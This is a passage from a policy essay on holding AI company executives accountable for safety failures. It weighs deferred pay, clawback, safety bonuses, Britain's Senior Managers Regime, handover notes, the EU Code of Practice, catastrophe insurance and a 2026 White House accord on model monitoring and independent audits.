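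The earlier evidence suggests that AI companies are more likely to spend too little on preventing rare catastrophes than too much, so some extra caution would probably be an improvement. The limits in Tsetis's proposal also mean that executives would have little to fear if they honestly considered a risk but misjudged it, or if they delayed a release.

But by tying liability to what an executive knew, his limits give executives more reason to know less, or at least to leave no evidence of what they knew. Ruth could ask her safety team to raise concerns only by phone. Delaware's rules on inspecting company records already give her some reason to do this, because shareholders considering a lawsuit can usually see minutes and board papers but not ordinary emails. They may never see a warning that didn't go to the board in writing. Safety would suffer too, because Omar can't act on a warning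 that nobody recorded.

Lawmakers could avoid this by holding executives liable for what they should have known, as Florida's consumer protection law does, or by requiring no knowledge at all, as in Park's case. Ruth would then gain much less from a phone call. She might even want a written record, because the directors won the second Boeing case largely because of their paperwork. However, some honest executives would be liable for faults they didn't know about. Companies that expect judges to reward paperwork may also produce too much of it, such as long memos defending a two-week testing period.

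## Pay, named duties and outside checks that outlast an executive

Nobody can sue Ruth until the harm has happened, and by then someone else may have agreed to pay on her behalf. Her company could have prepared for this in 2027, while she still wanted a bonus. Most methods for doing so come from banking, where executives collected large bonuses before the 2008 crisis for business that later failed.

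### Pay that stays at risk

Deferral means paying part of an award years after the executive earned it. Malus lets a board cancel pay it hasn't yet handed over, and clawback lets it recover pay the executive has already received. Each can give executives a reason to consider longer-term results without keeping them in the job.

The effect depends on how much money stays at risk. In the earlier example, a $200 million safety programme cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5% for ten years, but the executive who funds it loses a $5 million bonus. She plans to leave and sell her $100 million of shares in three years. The table shows how different pay rules would change her decision.

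| Pay rule | Funding the programme gains her | Funding it costs her | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sells her shares after three years | $1.5 million | $5 million | −$3.5 million |
| The same, but the company recovers the bonus after an accident | $1.5 million | $4.5 million | −$3 million |
| She must keep her shares for ten years | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |
| She must keep her shares, and the bonus is recoverable | $5 million | $4.5 million | +$0.5 million |
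| She sells after three years, but the board ignores the programme's cost when it sets her bonus | $1.5 million | $0 | +$1.5 million |

Clawback does little because the accident is unlikely. Without the programme, the chance of an accident within ten years is about 10%, so a recoverable $5 million bonus is still worth about $4.5 million to her. Under the last rule, she gets the bonus whether or not she funds the programme. Making it recoverable would increase her expected gain from funding the programme by only $250,000, because the programme lowers the risk by five percentage points. Locking up her shares works much better because they are worth twenty times as much as the bonus.

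These figures leave out her share of the programme's cost, about $670,000, which would push the fourth result slightly below zero and leave only the last rule clearly favouring the programme. A board may therefore achieve more by not punishing safety spending than by trying to recover a bonus years later, although it would have to stop managers from relabelling product work as safety.

A lock on shares also works only to the extent that the accident hurts the share price. If an attack on hospitals lowered the price by only 2%, she would lose $2 million, and the programme would be worth about $100,000 to her over ten years. Malus can correct this if the board is willing to use it, because the board can cancel all of her locked shares however the market reacts. If she thought there was a one in five chance that the board would do this, the programme would be worth about $1 million to her.

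Banks have taken large sums from executives who had already left. In 2016 regulators fined the American bank Wells Fargo because staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. John Stumpf, the chief executive, gave up $41 million of unvested shares shortly before he retired that October. In April 2017 the board took back another $28 million it had already paid him. It took about $67 million in all from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches. Nearly four-fifths of the two executives' losses were awards they had not yet turned into cash, which are much easier to cancel than money already paid is to recover.

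In 2020, Goldman Sachs cut or sought to recover about $174 million of current and former executives' pay over money it had raised in 2012 and 2013 for 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund that insiders looted. Those who lost pay included Lloyd Blankfein, who had stepped down as chief executive two years earlier.

Both boards acted after public scandals and heavy fines, and in both cases somebody at the bank had been dishonest, whereas a safety test may be shortened without any dishonesty. British banking rules are more useful here because they let a bank cut deferred pay after a serious failure of risk management, even if nobody lied.

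It is much harder to tell whether deferral makes executives more careful. Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal (2017) compared companies whose shareholders had narrowly approved or narrowly rejected proposals for long-term executive pay. Those that approved the proposals later invested more in innovation and eventually performed better. But Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp (2022) showed in a theoretical model of banking that a very long compulsory deferral can backfire. Managers value distant pay less, so it becomes an expensive way to motivate them, and the bank may respond by giving them weaker incentives to manage risk.

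A badly chosen clawback trigger can also replace one problem with another. Lilian Chan and colleagues (2015) studied American companies that adopted rules for clawing back pay after accounting errors. Managers at these companies adjusted the accounts less but made more cuts to spending such as research.

In October 2025, British regulators cut the time for which banks hold back part of senior managers' bonuses from up to seven years to four. In the example, the programme would be worth $3.5 million to the executive if her shares were locked for seven years, but only $2 million if they were locked for four. Firms had complained that the deferral rules made recruitment harder, and in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), respondents still described the rules as uncompetitive with those of other countries.

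Competition for staff also weakens deferral, because a new employer can replace whatever the old one cancels. In the model by Acharya and colleagues, employees escape the consequences of their decisions by changing employers. From 2017, British regulators tried to prevent this by letting a former employer trigger cuts to the replacement award. AI companies have no such arrangement, and a rival that wants to hire a head of research can compensate them for the shares they forfeit.

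### Bonuses for safety

A board can pay executives for meeting safety targets without waiting for an accident, but it has to decide what to measure.

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. Safety made up a quarter of the formula for its executives' bonuses that year. In 2011 the company told shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history", and it paid the safety part of the bonuses. After an outcry, the executives gave that money to a fund for the victims' families.

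One measure in Transocean's bonus formula was the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked. In a company with 18,000 workers who each work 2,000 hours a year, 11 deaths raise that rate by about 0.06, as much as 11 broken fingers would. A drop in minor injuries elsewhere can easily offset that increase. Transocean's board could have overruled the formula, and had withheld bonuses the year before, after four workers died.

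After the door panel blew out in January 2024, Boeing changed the annual bonus formula in its commercial aircraft division. Financial results had decided 75% of the bonus, and under the new formula safety and quality decided 60%. This addresses the problem in the executive's $5 million bonus fairly directly, since a manager who slows production to fix a fault now loses on the financial part but gains on the larger safety and quality part. The effect still depends on how Boeing measures quality, and the formula covers a single year, while the 737 MAX's faults took longer than that to cause a crash.

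Microsoft's change was smaller. After Chinese hackers broke into American officials' email accounts in 2023, a government review board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. The company then tied a third of the individual-performance portion of senior leaders' bonuses to cybersecurity. If that portion were 30% of the bonus, security would determine 10% of the whole bonus. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also asked Microsoft's board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024, and it paid him $5.2 million, about half of what he would have received. His total pay still rose by 63% to $79.1 million, nearly all of it in shares.

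An AI company that rewarded executives for reporting few incidents would repeat Transocean's mistake. OpenAI found its breach of the Australian Medicare portal only because it searched its old logs. A bonus for a low incident count would have given its managers a reason not to search them.

A better target would reward precautions, such as running every planned test for its full length or quickly fixing the weaknesses that outside evaluators find. Somebody whose bonus doesn't depend on the release date should check the results. Even then, managers could plan easier tests. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita (2022) reviewed the social and environmental targets in executive pay at the largest American companies and found that outsiders usually couldn't tell whether the targets were demanding. Publishing safety targets at the start of the year would at least make it harder for a board to lower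 them quietly later in the year.

### Naming the person in charge

Deferred pay and malus are useful only if a board can find out whose decision it was. Britain's Senior Managers Regime tries to settle this in advance for financial firms. It began in 2016, after the public had watched banks fail without many bankers answering for it. Two regulators run it, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England. It works in five steps:

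1. A regulator decides whether someone is fit to be a senior manager, usually before they start.
2. The firm gives the regulator a statement of what that manager is responsible for. Many firms must also draw up a map of all their managers' duties, which should reveal any area that nobody is in charge of.
3. When somebody new takes over, the firm gives them the information they need, including known problems.
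4. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.
5. The regulator can still act after the manager leaves, and generally has six years from when it learns of the misconduct.

The last step suits latent harm well. Delaware's time limit for suing Ruth would usually have run out before anyone knew about the fault, but under the British rule the six years would begin when the regulator found out.

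When a manager moves to another financial firm, the old employer must provide a reference covering six years and update it if new information comes to light, according to Walker Morris' *The impact on onboarding and exit procedures of Senior Managers*. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* explains that, under new FCA guidance, if a manager leaves during an investigation, the firm should consider mentioning suspected misconduct if it is serious and the firm has good grounds, but should not pass on mere suspicions.

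One case closely resembles a rushed AI release. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system that failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Carlos Abarca, its chief information officer, had not made sure that the bank properly checked whether its supplier was ready. The PRA fined him £81,620 in 2023, five years after the failure, when he had already left the bank. The bank's own fine was almost 600 times larger, but the regulators had still held a particular manager responsible for accepting too little evidence that a system was safe to launch.

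Such cases are rare. In the regime's first four and a half years, the FCA opened 34 investigations, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* later put the total at 64 investigations, more than half of them unfinished, and still only one FCA penalty. In City A.M.'s *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*, Susan Hawley, who runs the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, said the regulator was "still dropping the ball on its enforcement".

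In the best-known case, a tribunal in 2025 upheld a fine and a ban on Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* explains that Staley had recklessly approved a misleading letter to the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. The case had little to do with managing risk, and as in most of the earlier cases, an untrue statement was easier to punish than poor oversight.

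Few penalties could also mean that managers behave better because they know their names are on the documents. In 2020 the PRA reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour, though firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that. More convincing evidence comes from several firms that wanted lighter rules. They told HM Treasury that Britain's focus on individual accountability was putting off foreign candidates, especially Americans. If executives turn down jobs because of the regime, they evidently take it seriously, though some of those it deters may be the careful ones.

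The government and regulators now want to halve the regime's burden. HM Treasury plans to remove the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities from legislation and let regulators write their own. It also plans to let firms appoint some senior managers without prior approval. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported in July that the necessary bill was before the House of Lords and likely to become law by the end of the year.

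Since April 2026, firms have had up to six months to tell regulators when a manager's duties change. HFW notes that if the duties change more than once in that time, firms need to send only the latest version. This removes a lot of pointless paperwork. But if Ruth gave a deputy charge of testing in March and took it back in June, the regulator might never see the deputy's name, and an investigator would have to rely on the firm's own records.

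Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which has covered banks since 2024 and insurers since 2025, ties executives' pay to named duties. A firm must generally defer at least 40% of a senior executive's variable pay for four years, and must reduce variable pay if the executive fails in their duties. If Ruth had earned a $5 million bonus for 2027 under this rule, $2 million would still have been unpaid when criminals attacked the hospitals in 2030. Regulators can also disqualify executives, but Parliament decided against giving them a general power to fine individuals for breaching their duties. British regulators have that power.

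### A handover note for an AI model

The British rules on handover could help Omar even if nobody penalised Ruth. The FCA's *SYSC 25.9 Handover procedures and material* requires covered firms to take all reasonable steps to give new senior managers and their supervisors the information they need to do the job. The FCA wants this to include possible breaches of the rules, regulators' unresolved concerns and a view of what to deal with first. It asks for judgement and opinion as well as facts, including the predecessor's opinions where possible.

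Executives sometimes leave too suddenly to write a handover note. TISA's *SMCR Handover Procedures, Living Will (December 2019)* (2019) describes the usual solution, a "living will" that managers keep up to date while in the post. A living will may also be more honest than a note written in someone's last week, because managers update it before they know which decisions will look bad.

A useful note for an AI model would cover at least:

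- the tests the company planned, how long each one ran, and who shortened or cancelled any of them
- the safety team's objections, in its own words, and the reason for overruling them
- the assumptions behind the release, such as a belief that criminals could not get round a particular safeguard, and what would prove them wrong
- incidents and near misses that the company has not fully explained
- where the model is running, who monitors it, and how quickly the company could withdraw it
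- what the outgoing executive would test next with another month and more computing power

Ruth has a reason to leave out the second item, so the safety team should write its own part. The board should also get a copy, so that Omar isn't the only person who knows. If Ruth signed a note saying that the company had completed its planned tests, Omar could not claim that he hadn't known, and an inquiry in 2030 could compare her statement with the logs instead of starting with the much harder question of whether two weeks was enough.

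AI companies that follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, already have to give European regulators some of this material. Before or soon after releasing one of the most capable models, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, when that reasoning would no longer hold, and how it decided to go ahead. The report also describes the resources its testers had, so the AI Office should be able to spot a two-week test. The company must update the report if something seriously undermines its reasoning.

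The Code also separates the people who create risk from those who watch it. Companies can comply by making the heads of research or products responsible for managing risks in their own areas, while another executive, who runs neither area, monitors them. A board committee oversees the work, and an internal auditor or similar person checks it. The board must see that all of them have enough staff, money, information and computing power, though the Code lets each company judge how much is enough.

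The Code is vague about pay. Companies promise to promote a healthy attitude to risk, for example by setting incentives that discourage staff who assess risks from taking too many. The Code doesn't set a minimum deferral for pay or require companies to recover bonuses, and it doesn't require a handover to a successor.

A gap in the rules on records could make Ruth harder to find. Companies must keep details of a model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must also track the key decisions in managing its risks, but the ten-year period doesn't clearly apply to those records. An inquiry in 2035 might therefore find the results of the two-week test but no record of why the test didn't run for eight weeks.

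The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the Code is voluntary and that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, but the fines apply to companies.

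### Insurance that charges for risk now

Insurance can make the risk of a distant accident affect this quarter's results. In the $200 million example, the company faces an expected loss of $300 million a year without the safety programme and $150 million with it. If an insurer covered the whole $30 billion and set premiums to match the risk, the programme would save the company $150 million a year. It would pay for itself in 16 months, well before the executive left, and would probably raise her bonus.

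Trout bases much of his case for insurance on this effect. He works for an AI insurance company, which could gain business from his proposals, but he also explains how insurance can fail. A company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them. Insurance makes the company more careful only if the insurer inspects its precautions and charges less for good ones. If the insurer couldn't tell whether the programme existed, cancelling it would save the company $200 million and leave the premium unchanged.

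Insurers can be short-sighted too. An underwriter who sells a lot of cheap policies this year may earn a bonus and leave a successor to pay the claims. Trout thinks regulators limit this fairly well. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

A more serious difficulty is that insurers may not cover the accidents that matter most, as Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on each claim. If a policy covered only $1 billion of the $30 billion loss, the programme would cut the premium by about $5 million a year and take 40 years to pay for itself.

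Trout therefore wants governments to require insurance for catastrophes, while leaving everyday faults to the ordinary market. He would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Companies could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary, because the subsidiary would have little independence from the executives it was supposed to watch.

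American nuclear operators share some of each other's losses. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator has to contribute, up to well over $100 million for each reactor it owns. That gives all of them a reason to worry about the most careless one. A similar arrangement among leading AI developers would have far fewer members, so each would bear a much larger share, and they would have to let an insurer see information they hide from their rivals. The risk would also be hard to price, because nobody knows whether the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is nearer 1% or 0.01%. Even a rough price would give a finance department a figure to compare with the cost of testing.

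### The White House accord

The newest outside check is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump, despite his opposition to regulation, signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the one-page text.

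If the companies do all this, they will keep some of what they know about a model when their chief executive changes. In Ruth's case, an auditor could have recorded in 2027 that the company had run only two of the eight weeks. The report would have gone to directors who might still be there in 2030, and Omar could have asked to read it on his first day.

But the accord is voluntary. It doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify how to test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that President Trump called the approach "self-policing". Trump later set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, but it has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

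According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), when officials met the companies on 3 December, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same January date to review their compliance.

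Each company will apparently choose and pay its own auditor, which is a well-known weakness. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories then polluted less.

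The six companies could copy this without waiting for Congress by paying into a common fund that assigns an auditor to each of them. AI audits would be harder to recheck than chimney emissions because there is no agreed measurement to take, but a second team could still confirm whether a company ran the tests it had planned.

The accord could also matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can influence what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. An injured patient could argue that Ruth fell short of a standard her industry had accepted. Shareholders might benefit too, because a letter from an auditor informing the board that a model had missed six weeks of tests would be much harder to explain away than the routine reports in the second Boeing case.
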